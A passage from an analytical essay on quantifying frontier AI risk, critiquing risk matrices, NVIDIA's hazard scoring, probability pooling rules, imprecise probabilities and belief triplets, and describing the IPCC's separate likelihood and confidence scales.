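Together, the conditions require the whole left column and bottom row to be green, and they allow no red in the second column or the second row from the bottom. A three-by-three grid with three colours therefore has only one permitted scheme, with five green cells, three yellow and one red. A four-by-four grid also has only one, with seven green cells, five yellow and four red.

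The rule about the bottom row is awkward for AI, where the gravest harms are often the ones developers consider least likely. A company whose lowest band covered everything under 1% could not color any cell in it red, even for a 0.9% chance of the worst catastrophe on the scale. The band is too wide because it groups a 0.9% chance with a one-in-a-billion chance.

### Reversed rankings

Even a matrix with the permitted colours can put two risks in the wrong order. Take a three-by-three grid that divides each axis into equal thirds, numbered 1 to 3. A risk with probability 0.34 and severity 0.34 falls just inside the middle band on both axes. It scores 2 × 2 = 4, and its cell is yellow. A risk with probability 0.32 and severity 1.0 scores 1 × 3 = 3, and its cell is green. The yellow risk has an expected loss of 0.34 × 0.34 ≈ 0.116, and the green risk has an expected loss of 0.32 × 1.0 = 0.32.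 The green risk's expected loss is about 2.8 times as large, but a company following the matrix would deal with the yellow risk first.

Weak consistency permits this error because it covers only the distinction between red and green. The grid also has poor resolution. Expected losses in its centre cell run from 1/9 to 4/9, a fourfold range, and the grid provides no basis for ranking two risks within that cell.

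Eight to Late reports Cox's finding that a risk matrix can do worse than random guessing when probability and severity are negatively correlated, so that worse outcomes are rarer. Suppose every risk lies on the line where probability equals 0.75 minus severity, and a two-by-two matrix splits both axes at 0.5. A risk with both values between 0.25 and 0.5 falls in the "low" cell and has an expected loss of between 0.125 and 0.141. Every other risk on the line is above 0.5 on one axis and below 0.25 on the other, which makes it "medium", yet its expected loss is below 0.125. Every medium risk is therefore smaller than every low one, so the matrix always ranks such a pair wrongly, while a coin toss would rank it correctly half the time.

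This line is an extreme case, but a mixture of frequent minor harms and rare severe ones is common. AI fits that pattern fairly well, since chatbots give wrong answers every day but nobody has yet used one to cause a pandemic.

Cox's results depend on treating risk as a product of two numbers. In a comment on the blog post, Glen Alleman, who worked on a crewed spaceflight programme, objected that probability and impact are both distributions. He said his programme defined the five levels of each axis in specific engineering terms, and that American defence guidance had dropped the multiplication. The post's author agreed that the theorem covers only analyses that define risk by a formula. Alleman's objection is a good one for a rocket engine, whose makers know what each level of damage looks like, but AI developers have much less knowledge on which to base such definitions.

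### Multiplying ranks

Another problem is that the category numbers only give an order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) compares them to places in a race, which show who came first but not by how much. Unlike category numbers, probabilities and weights can be multiplied, because 20% really is twice 10%. Nobody would multiply "high" by "moderate", Krisper points out, but once those words become 3 and 2, their product of 6 looks like a measurement.

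He takes an example from Cox and colleagues in which one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both leaks would arguably get the highest frequency rating. The small leaks would be rated negligible in severity and a medium risk overall, while the large leak would be rated a high risk. But the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

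The direction of the numbering can also decide the result. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014), in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, reviewed 30 oil-industry papers that recommended matrices. A higher number meant a worse risk in 25 of them and a lesser risk in the other five. The reviewers applied both conventions to a published drilling example with six categories on each axis. The expected losses in the table below use the midpoints they chose for each cost range.

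| Outcome | Probability | Cost | Expected loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $3m | $1.2m | 20 (ranked 1st) | 6 (ranked 2nd) |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $12.5m | $1.25m | 15 (ranked 2nd) | 8 (ranked 3rd) |
| Blowout | 5% | $50m | $2.5m | 12 (ranked 3rd) | 5 (ranked 1st) |

The blowout has the largest expected loss, and it moves from last place to first when the company reverses the numbering of its categories. Thomas and colleagues then kept the example fixed and varied the width of the categories on one axis at a time. The ranking changed again in three of the four arrangements they tried.

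They also measured how far the scores distort the quantities they represent. Their "lie factor" is the proportional change in the real quantity divided by the proportional change in the score. In the drilling matrix, moving from the third cost category to the fourth raises the typical loss by 380% but the score by only 33%, which gives a lie factor of 11.4. In one published matrix, the lie factor on the probability axis averaged 5,935. All 30 papers broke at least one of Cox's conditions, so these faults occur in ordinary practice as well as in theory.

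### NVIDIA's hazard score

The chip company NVIDIA, which also develops AI models, multiplies ranks in its own risk framework. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, set out the version that applies from August 2025. It scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 for "very low probability" to 4 for "high probability". Each of the other four factors is worth 0.5, 1 or 2, with more points for harms that are permanent, instantaneous, hard to detect or random.

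A highly probable hazard therefore gets only four times the probability score of a very improbable one, though the real probabilities might differ by a factor of thousands. The severity term has a more serious gap, because it includes how long a harm lasts and how fast it arrives but not how many people it affects. A very improbable hazard that is permanent, instantaneous, latent and random scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, whether it would kill one person or a million. A highly probable hazard with the middle value on every other factor also scores 16 (4 × 2 × 2).

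Krisper points out that in an older engineering method, making a fault easier to detect lowers its score without removing the hazard. Detectability raises the same problem in NVIDIA's template for a disinformation hazard, which counts a hidden watermark as a control because it makes AI-generated content easier to detect. The watermark may well limit the damage if somebody checks for it in time, but it doesn't help a person who has already acted on the false information. The template also lists an initial score of 49, which the formula cannot produce because the highest possible score below 64 is 48.

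Simkin and colleagues accept that the exact number means little and argue that relative levels of risk across models and types of harm are far more valuable, but multiplying ranks can get those relative levels wrong.

NVIDIA does not use this score to set its main tiers. A preliminary assessment ranks each model from 1 to 5 on intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest rank becomes the model's category. This is a sounder use of ordinal numbers, since picking the highest requires only that the ranks be in order. A model with a "wide variety of undefined capabilities" goes into the top category, which requires a detailed assessment and an independent committee's approval. In effect this is precautionary placement, since not knowing what a model can do is enough to put it there. The company said in 2025 that it was not developing frontier models, but SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia expands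 open AI model portfolio and enlists partners for frontier development* (2026) reported in March that NVIDIA had begun a collaboration to build them.

### One cell, many possible risks

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) "strongly recommend" risk matrices to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They suggest using a matrix to compare catastrophic risks with one another and with ordinary business risks, or to rank the sources of a catastrophe, such as the ways a user might bypass a model's safeguards. They warn that likelihood estimates for the catastrophes themselves may be highly speculative.

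They also warn that a rating depends on how finely an assessor divides the risks. Suppose a company puts the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack at 10%. If it instead lists ten kinds of attack at about 1% each, each may land in a lower row, although the total danger is the same. A company could do this honestly, but it would also be an easy way to get a favourable colour.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the Act defines risk as a "combination" of the probability and severity of harm but supplies no method for combining them. They fear "risk hacking", in which companies that control the method use it to get their systems classified too low. A lower classification can save a company a lot of money. In car safety, according to Krisper, a small change to a borderline rating can move a component from the strictest safety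 level to the next one down and halve its development cost.

Agreed boundaries and rules for listing risks would prevent much of this. But an assessor would still have to choose one cell when the evidence fits several, which is the most important defect under deep uncertainty.

The overall probability of the five-step biological attack lay anywhere between one in 100,000 and one in 32. On a grid that divides probability into equal thirds, this whole range sits in the bottom row, so an assessor could fill in the matrix without noticing any difficulty. On a grid where each row covers a tenfold range, it stretches over four rows. If the assessor picks the middle of the range on that scale, about one in 1,800, the attack goes in the same row as a mechanical fault that engineers have observed once in every 1,800 trials over many years. Better evidence would hardly change the estimate for the fault,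 but it could move the attack up or down by more than a row, perhaps into another tier.

Severity may be just as uncertain. If the attack could plausibly fall in any of four severity columns as well, the evidence could fit up to 16 cells, some green and some red. Ziosi and colleagues make the related point that AI risk in general may consist of several interacting scenarios instead of a single dominant one. They list as an open problem how to present risk estimates without hiding the uncertainty or the variety of scenarios.

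### The case for keeping matrices

Many people who run risk workshops defend matrices. Julian Talbot (2018) argues that they prompt discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating, and that they keep participants on track and draw attention to the highest priorities. He accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. When Reidar Bratvold presented the findings of the 2014 paper he co-wrote, practitioners told him that matrices were still good communication tools. He answered that using them means "we are having the wrong conversation", according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*.

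In his own paper, Thomas and colleagues are slightly more generous. They concede that a matrix may be better than doing nothing, because any method that makes people discuss risks will help. But they knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

The argument for screening is stronger, and Cox's theorem partly supports it. In a matrix that meets his conditions, every red risk is larger than every green one, so a company with hundreds of familiar hazards can use it to pick out the obvious cases at either end. This works only if the company can place each hazard in a cell with some confidence. The argument applies less well to a new AI model near a capability threshold, because the company is then judging a single borderline case, and a matrix is least dependable near its boundaries.

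### Possible repairs

Logarithmic axes correct much of the ranking error. If each category covers values ten times as large as the one before, assessors can add the category numbers instead of multiplying them, and each extra point stands for roughly a tenfold increase in expected loss. Because each cell covers a hundredfold range, the matrix can still misorder two risks whose totals differ by one, but not by two or more, as long as every category has an upper and a lower limit. The two risks in the earlier reversal would share a cell on this grid. But somebody still has to supply numbers for the categories, and for many AI harms those numbers are missing.

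Koessler and Schuett suggest giving severity more weight than likelihood, so that a global catastrophe would have the highest priority even in a middle likelihood row. This is reasonable where likelihoods are poorly known. Giving it the highest priority in the bottom row too would conflict with Cox's conditions, unless the company set that row's lower limit above zero. Where likelihood is too uncertain to rate, they propose rating vulnerability instead, which means judging how well existing controls would prevent or contain the harm. This is often easier because developers know more about their own safeguards than about the number of would-be attackers. They can still be wrong about those safeguards, as Anthropic was about the gap in its filters.

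Another approach is to make the ratings less subjective. In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, Murphy and Matthews (2026) replace direct guesses about likelihood and impact with 64 observable factors, such as how sensitive the data are and how often security incidents have occurred. They designed the scheme mainly for organisations outside the AI industry, which can check most of these factors. The scheme should make assessors more likely to agree. But a harm that has never happened has no past incidents to count, and assessors could still agree on a score that barely reflects the danger.

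None of these changes lets an assessor mark more than one cell. The simplest fix is to shade every cell consistent with the evidence. The biological attack would then appear as a column of four shaded cells and the mechanical fault as a single cell. Shading can also show how probability and severity depend on each other. If an attack could be either small and fairly likely or huge and very unlikely, the shaded cells would form a diagonal, and the corner for huge and likely attacks would stay blank.

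A tier system that uses shaded regions needs two rules. The first specifies which shaded cell sets the tier. If it is the highest, a model faces stricter safeguards until its developer can rule out the worst cases, and under very deep uncertainty almost every model would start in the top tier. The second specifies how much evidence is needed to leave a cell blank, because otherwise a developer could get a lower tier by shading fewer cells. Even with both rules, readers could not tell which shaded cell was most plausible or whether the assessors had missed a kind of harm.

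A third axis for strength of knowledge would give each placement a grade such as weak, moderate or strong. This would distinguish the fault from the attack even if both sat in the same cell. But a grade of "weak" does not show how far the true risk might be from the marked cell, or in which direction, so the grade works better alongside shading than instead of it. The company would also have to keep the grade out of the score. NVIDIA's formula multiplies predictability, which partly reflects how well people understand a hazard, by frequency and severity, so nobody can recover the predictability rating from the total. A five-by-five grid with three grades has 75 possible results, and the company would need to decide beforehand which of them change a model's tier. For example, it might treat a yellow cell with weak knowledge as red until further tests are complete.

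## Probability distributions, intervals and unassigned belief

A company that shades four cells of a risk matrix shows that its evidence is weak, but not where in those cells the risk probably lies or how much of the range is above its limit. Probabilities can express both, but they require specific figures, and people disagree about whether anyone knows enough about AI catastrophes to give them honestly.

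### The case for a number

Supporters of using probabilities argue that every deployment decision implies a probability of catastrophe. Suppose a company values the benefits of releasing a model at $10 billion and puts the cost of a catastrophe at $1 trillion. If it weighs expected gains against expected losses, release makes sense only when the probability of catastrophe is below 1% ($10 billion ÷ $1 trillion). A company that releases the model is therefore acting as if the probability is below 1%, and its judgement is harder to dispute if it doesn't state the number.

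Inferring a probability from a release decision assumes that the company can put a value on both outcomes and chooses by expected value. A company that releases a model because its rivals have released theirs has not made that calculation. Even a company that had made it would reveal only whether its probability was above or below 1%, since it would release the model at either 0.9% or one in a billion. A decision can also imply a probability that no evidence supports.

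Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed a second argument, based on betting, in the 1920s and 1930s. Suppose a trader is willing to sell one ticket for $2 that pays $100 if a catastrophe happens this year, and another for $97 that pays $100 if it doesn't. A buyer who takes both leaves the trader with $99 in income and a $100 payout, whatever happens. To rule out guaranteed losses like this, the trader has to set prices that obey the rules of probability.

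The argument assumes that the trader has a single price for each ticket, at which he would either buy or sell. Someone who thinks the probability is between 0.1% and 3% could instead buy the catastrophe ticket for up to 10 cents, sell it for $3 or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between, so nobody can force a sure loss on him. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that rational belief should avoid sure losses, respond to relevant evidence and ignore irrelevant differences in how a situation is presented, and that imprecise probabilities meet these demands better than precise ones.

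The philosopher Adam Elga identified a problem with this freedom to refuse. In his example, someone is offered two bets on the same claim, one after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if the person's probability for the claim runs from 10% to 80%, each bet has an expected loss at one end of the range, so they may turn down both. This objection is serious for a general theory of rational choice, but it matters less to a company deciding on a single release, because there is rarely a matching bet on offer.

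The most practical argument for numbers is that people can check and combine them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that a forecast of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove wrong, whereas a forecast of ten times more damage is clearly wrong if losses stay flat. With numbers, analysts can also multiply the estimates for each step of an attack and add up separate risks, and regulators can enforce a limit.

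Probability estimates for the rarest events are hard to check against what happens. If one expert puts the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 3%, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% on the first estimate and 74% on the second. Ten such years would barely favour the first estimate. It would take about a century without a catastrophe to favour it by 20 to one, even if nothing else about the world changed. Combining probabilities also requires knowing how they depend on one another, which cannot be worked out from the probabilities alone.

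Some writers doubt that a numerical probability always exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes John Maynard Keynes, who denied in 1921 that anyone could give a numerical value to the probability of every argument. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, hold that no valid method exists for quantifying some important elements of risk. The arguments for numbers are good reasons to want a probability before acting, but weaker reasons to think that the evidence supplies one.

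### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Researchers have built detailed numerical models of AI risk in cybersecurity. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack. At one end, an amateur tricks a small firm into paying a false invoice; at the other, a leading state agency steals secrets. The rest include data theft, ransomware and sabotage of the power grid. Each model multiplies four factors:

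expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The researchers split each attack into steps and multiplied the chances of completing each step to get the attack's probability of success. They first estimated the damage without AI. For ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, they assumed that ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, that 6.4% of attempts succeed, and that each success causes about $0.8 million in damage. That comes to roughly $102 million a year.

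AI's effect is harder to estimate because no data connect an AI model's test scores to successful crimes. The researchers chose tasks of increasing difficulty from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For each task, they asked what the factors would be if that task were the hardest an AI model could do. Nine of the 43 security experts they approached agreed to answer for the small-company ransomware risk model. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts then discussed their reasons and answered again. For the other eight risk models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

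The researchers fitted a curve to each expert's range for each factor, then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run picked an expert at random, drew a value from each of that expert's curves and multiplied the values. Many thousands of runs produced a distribution of possible yearly damage. Because each run used a single expert's figures, the distribution preserved the differences between optimists and pessimists.

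In seven of the nine models, the AI of autumn 2025 raised expected damage compared with having no AI, and a hypothetical AI that could do every task in the benchmarks raised it further. The exceptions were espionage and ransomware against large companies, where the simulated experts' answers implied that 2025 AI slightly reduced the damage. The researchers think this was partly because the simulated experts expected the tools to hinder attackers, and partly because they gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average by cutting off the most expensive outcomes.

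The distributions are wide, as the results for small-company ransomware show. Using the simulated experts' answers, the researchers estimated a 5% chance that yearly damage with 2025 AI would be below $8.8 million and a 5% chance that it would be above $1.75 billion. With AI that could do every benchmark task, these limits rose to $30 million and $2.9 billion. The gap between them grew by more than $1 billion, although the ratio of the upper limit to the lower one fell from about 200 to about 96.

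The spread in dollars grew with capability in almost all of the nine models. Whether it also grew relative to the size of the risk depended on who made the estimates. The human experts gave increasing weight to extreme losses as the assumed AI improved, which is reasonable because nobody had yet seen such systems. The simulated experts showed no clear pattern. A company that relied on simulated experts might therefore seem no less certain about its most advanced AI models than about its other models, even though human experts become less certain as capability grows.

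Even the human experts' ranges were an inconsistent measure of their uncertainty. An expert whose guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08. In a separate check of the method, the researchers planted three false probabilities among the twelve they gave a reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one person, in a field with plenty of past incidents.

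Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their models assume that attackers can get around every safeguard and that defences do not improve, and they leave out attacks that nobody has thought of. The methodology paper adds that the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about averages, so the results probably understate risks dominated by rare, enormous losses, which the highest tiers are meant to control.

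### Networks that take in new evidence

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends using Bayesian networks to keep such estimates up to date. In these diagrams, each node is a variable with a probability for each of its possible states, and arrows show which variables influence which. If tests show that a new model writes much better phishing emails, an algorithm recalculates the probabilities for every other variable, including the final harm.

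The nine cyber models are also Bayesian networks, but simplified ones, built mainly to turn a test score into a distribution of damage. Jackson and colleagues want developers to keep adding incidents, test results and expert opinions to track how close a model is to a risk threshold. They illustrate the idea with phishing but do not propose a threshold. They also argue that Monte Carlo simulation typically needs historical data, which AI risks lack. The cyber study weakens this contrast with Bayesian networks, because it ran a Monte Carlo simulation inside one and relied heavily on expert judgement.

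Their networks can record how firmly an expert holds an estimate by treating it as if it came from a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert thinks that 3% of one type of attack succeed. If the estimate counts as 100 observations and 100 real attacks then fail, it falls to 3/200, or 1.5%. If it counts as 1,000 observations, it falls only to 30/1,100, or about 2.7%. Two experts who both say 3% can therefore reach different estimates from the same evidence. But the number of observations comes from the experts' own confidence, which the cyber study suggests is unreliable.

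Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data exist for validating a network of intolerable AI risks. They suggest testing whether experts recognise its structure, whether it leaves out important variables, and whether it would have predicted later incidents. The structure would also need regular revision, because new evidence changes the probabilities in a network but does not add pathways its builders missed.

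### From worst cases to families of risk curves

A full distribution is only one way of treating uncertainty. In 1996 the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell described six, numbered 0 to 5. At Level 0, an analyst asks only whether a hazard exists. At Level 1, the analyst describes the worst case without giving its probability. Companies that set AI capability thresholds by asking whether large-scale harm is possible are working close to Levels 0 and 1.

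Level 2 replaces the worst case with a plausible upper bound. American regulators have treated cancer risks this way. The National Academies describe estimates that run from a plausible upper bound down to zero, unless direct human evidence supports a higher minimum. Level 3 uses a best estimate. According to the National Academies, the White House budget office asked for both kinds of estimate in 2006, calling for "a range of plausible risk estimates, including central or expected estimates".

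At Level 4 the analyst draws a risk curve, which shows the yearly probability of exceeding each level of loss. It might show a 1% chance of more than 1,000 deaths and a 0.1% chance of more than a million. This single curve combines randomness with uncertainty about which model of the world is right. At Level 5 the analyst separates the two by drawing a family of curves, one for each expert or hypothesis. Curves that lie far apart show a disagreement about the odds that the average curve hides and that more research might resolve.

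Suppose three experts put the yearly probability of a catastrophe from a model at 0.1%, 0.5% and 3%, and that the model needs a higher tier if the probability is above 1%. The treatment chosen can decide the tier:

| Treatment | Result | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, worst case | A catastrophe is possible | Higher |
| Level 2, upper bound | 3% | Higher |
| Level 3, middle estimate | 0.5% | Lower |
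| Level 4, average probability | 1.2% | Higher |
| Level 5, all estimates | Two below 1%, one above | Unsettled |

### How the pooling rule decides the tier

The 1.2% in the table is the arithmetic mean, (0.1 + 0.5 + 3) ÷ 3. The geometric mean is the cube root of 0.1 × 0.5 × 3, or about 0.53%, which puts the model in the lower tier even though the experts and their evidence are the same.

The arithmetic mean suits cases where each expert has a rival theory and each theory has a one-in-three chance of being right. It depends heavily on the highest estimate. If the third expert had said 2.3%, the mean would have been about 0.97% and the tier would have changed. The geometric mean treats the estimates as readings on a logarithmic scale, which makes sense if the experts have all read the same evidence with some error. The third expert would have to say more than 20% to push the geometric mean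 over the limit. But very low estimates pull it down sharply, and if one expert says zero, the result is zero whatever the others say.

An analyst can adjust the geometric mean so that the probabilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe add up to 100%, which leaves it at about 0.53% here. Another advantage of the adjusted mean is that experts who all accept what new evidence implies get the same answer whether they pool their estimates before or after learning it, whereas the arithmetic mean can give different answers.

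A company's choice of software may determine how experts' estimates are combined without anyone discussing it. The cyber study's simulation picks each expert equally often, so the average of its results is an arithmetic mean. With these three experts, that mean would put the model in the higher tier. A company could easily pick the more convenient rule after seeing the estimates, so it should have to name the rule beforehand.

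### Intervals and sets of distributions

An analyst can also decline to pool the estimates. An interval probability gives a lower and an upper probability, in this case 0.1% and 3%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* defines them by starting with a set of probability functions, *P*, each of which gives a probability *p*(*X*) to an event *X*:

lower probability of *X* = the greatest lower bound of *p*(*X*) across the set

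upper probability of *X* = the least upper bound of *p*(*X*) across the set

upper probability of *X* = 1 − lower probability of not-*X*

The last formula gives a probability of no catastrophe from 97% to 99.9%. Many researchers call the underlying set a credal set, which *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) defines as a closed, convex set of probability measures. A closed set includes its boundary, and a convex set includes every weighted average of its members. The experts' set therefore contains every probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 3%, including both means that led to different tiers.

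The set can contain information that the interval loses. Suppose each expert thinks that a new safeguard would halve the risk. The interval would then be 0.05% to 1.5%, which overlaps heavily with the original 0.1% to 3%. Someone who saw only the two intervals could not tell whether the safeguard would help, although all three experts agree that it would.

An analyst takes account of new evidence by updating every probability in the set. Suppose a test of the model gives a result that is five times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. The interval falls to between 0.02% and about 0.61%, entirely below the limit. A ratio of just over three would have been enough to bring the whole interval below the limit. When an interval crosses the limit, an analyst can therefore calculate how strong the evidence for a lower tier would have to be, provided the experts agree on how to interpret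 the test.

Analysts can also use intervals in larger models. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes credal networks, which extend Bayesian networks by allowing imprecise probabilities at each node. The cyber study considered credal networks and accepted that they represent missing knowledge cleanly, but it used ordinary Bayesian networks, partly because calculations with credal networks can be demanding.

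### Belief, disbelief and ignorance

Another method leaves part of an expert's belief unassigned. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die that has three faces hidden. Of the visible faces, one has a star and two are blank. The evidence directly supports a star on one face in six and rules it out on two, and nothing is known about the other three.

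Lohn writes this as a triplet, [*C*, *N*, *I*], whose parts add up to 1. For AI risk, *C* is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, *N* is certainty that it won't, and *I* is ignorance. Three quantities follow:

Belief = *C*

Plausibility = *C* + *I* = 1 − *N*

probability = *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*)

The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], so a star has a Belief of 1/6, a Plausibility of 4/6 and a probability of 1/3.

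Two experts can then give the same probability while claiming very different amounts of knowledge. An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant, and one with the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] claims to know almost nothing, but both triplets produce a probability of 25%.

The probability depends on the conversion method, however. Lohn's formula leaves out ignorance and compares only the evidence on each side. Another common method splits ignorance equally between the outcomes, which would give the second expert a probability of 49.9%.

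Combining triplets requires more choices. Under Dempster's rule, an analyst multiplies the experts' assessments and discards any combination in which one expert's evidence for a catastrophe meets another's evidence against it. The analyst then scales up what remains so that it adds to 1. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance instead. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. Before any scaling, the combined certainty in a catastrophe for three experts is:

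(*C*₁ + *I*₁)(*C*₂ + *I*₂)(*C*₃ + *I*₃) − *I*₁*I*₂*I*₃

The three experts gave only probabilities, so an analyst has to decide how much ignorance lies behind each. One reading is that they have none, which makes the first triplet [0.001, 0.999, 0]. Another treats each expert as 30% reliable and assigns the other 70% to ignorance, which makes it [0.0003, 0.2997, 0.7]. A third treats each figure as the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe and assumes no evidence against one, which makes it [0.001, 0, 0.999]. The results, with all three experts combined at once, are:

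| Assumed ignorance | Rule | Belief | Plausibility | Against the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Dempster | 0.000016% | 0.000016% | Below |
| None | Yager | 0.000015% | 3.6% | Unsettled |
| 70% | Dempster | 0.53% | 35% | Unsettled |
| All but the stated figure | Either | 3.6% | 100% | Above |

Dempster's rule gives about one in 6.4 million in the first row because it counts each low estimate as separate evidence against a catastrophe. Counting them separately makes little sense if all three experts have read the same system card. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a version of the geometric mean, which gives about 0.53% if they report no ignorance.

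These results are a strong reason not to build triplets from existing probabilities. Lohn's better suggestion is to ask experts directly how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. He accepts that the variety of rules, and the strange results they can give, are an important shortcoming. He also warns that experts have more practice estimating probabilities than Belief or Plausibility. The answers to the two extra questions would show outsiders whether a low estimate came from evidence of safety or from a lack of evidence of danger, even if nobody ever combined them.

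### Are intervals too wide to use?

Critics of intervals object that those reflecting the full uncertainty are often too wide to guide action. The interval for the five-step biological attack spanned a factor of more than 3,000, and each further uncertain step would widen it. Adding risks causes a similar problem. If ten dangers each have an upper probability of 3%, their upper bounds add up to 30%, but the total could be that high only if the most pessimistic estimate were right for all ten. *Plausible Upper Bounds* (1997), a study of cancer risk, distinguishes the worry that such totals are improbable from the worry that they are misleading.

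Part of the problem that the objection attributes to the interval comes from the evidence. When the experts' estimates range from 0.1% to 3%, a single figure of 1.2% determines the tier only because someone chose a rule for pooling them. With an interval, the company needs a decision rule instead, and *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed several. The evidence doesn't settle which rule to use in either case, but outsiders can see that choice more easily when the company reports an interval.

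A more serious difficulty, which Vallinder examines in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, is that very wide intervals may never narrow. If a set contains every probability between 0 and 1, some members start so close to 0 or 1 that no realistic amount of evidence will move them far, and the interval stays as wide as before. A company that began from complete ignorance about a model could then test it for years without narrowing its interval.

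Bradley replies that a large class of imprecise probabilities avoids this. A formula from the statistician Peter Walley shows how an interval can start at 0 to 100% and still respond to evidence. After *n* trials without a failure, one version puts the probability of failure on the next trial between 0 and 2/(*n* + 2). After 300 trials, the upper probability is about 0.7%. The formula works because it limits how much evidence it takes to shift any probability distribution in the set behind the interval. That limit is an assumption. The formula also needs repeated trials, so it would help far more with estimating a model's refusal rate than with estimating the probability of a pandemic.

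New information can widen an interval, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and an honest observer knows both the result and whether an unrelated claim is true. The observer reveals only that "the coin landed heads" and the claim are either both true or both false. The probability of heads was 50%, but it now equals the probability of the claim, which might be anywhere from 0 to 100%. So if a risk tier's interval widens after testing, the testing wasn't necessarily bad.

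### How exact are the endpoints?

Intervals can also be falsely precise. An expert who cannot justify an estimate of 1.2% may be no better able to justify limits of exactly 0.1% and 3%. Some philosophers have responded with richer models. Lyon (2017) combines imprecise probabilities with a model of vagueness, so that a probability can belong to an expert's range to some degree. *The Dispositional Account of Credence* represents a person's state of belief as a set of sets of probability functions. These models may describe belief more accurately, but a company would find them hard to explain to a regulator.

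A simpler approach is to use coarse bands. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) recommend estimating AI risks by order of magnitude, such as 0.1% to 1% or 1% to 10%, where there is no historical basis for precise figures. This removes some false precision but brings back the sharp boundaries of a risk matrix.

The exact value of an endpoint matters most when it is close to the limit. With a limit of 1%, the tier is the same whether the experts' upper probability is 2.5%, 3% or 4%, but it changes between 0.9% and 1.1%, and nobody can measure the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe that finely. A company could round its endpoints and publish the assumption behind each one, so that a regulator who doubted the 3% would know whose reasoning to examine.

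## The IPCC's two scales: likelihood and confidence

A probability range of 0.1% to 3% could be based on ten years of research or on three quick guesses. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, shows the difference by grading its findings on two scales. Likelihood is the probability that an event occurs or that a statement is true. Confidence is a judgement of how well the evidence and expert agreement support a finding, and it is not a probability. AI companies rarely attach a similar confidence rating to a risk tier.

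### From one scale to two

The IPCC's first two assessments, in 1990 and 1995, treated uncertainty only in a rudimentary way, according to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), a history written mostly by IPCC authors. In 2000, Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first guidance on uncertainty for all three IPCC working groups, which cover climate science, the impacts of climate change and ways to cut emissions. They gave each level of confidence a range of probabilities, so that "very low confidence" meant 0 to 5% and "medium confidence" meant 33 to 67%. They also asked authors to judge the amount of evidence and how far experts agreed.

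This mixed up how likely a statement was to be true with how strong the evidence was. Authors might report medium confidence because good studies put the chance of something near 50%, or because hardly anyone had studied it. The problem was worse at the bottom of the scale. Very low confidence in a statement meant that it was almost certainly false, and a scientist needs good evidence to claim that.

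For the Fourth Assessment, the IPCC (2005) issued new guidance that assigned probability ranges to words such as "likely". The guidance left authors a lot of freedom, and the IPCC's three working groups continued to take different approaches. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field et al., 2010) removed the probabilities from the confidence scale and explained how confidence relates to likelihood.

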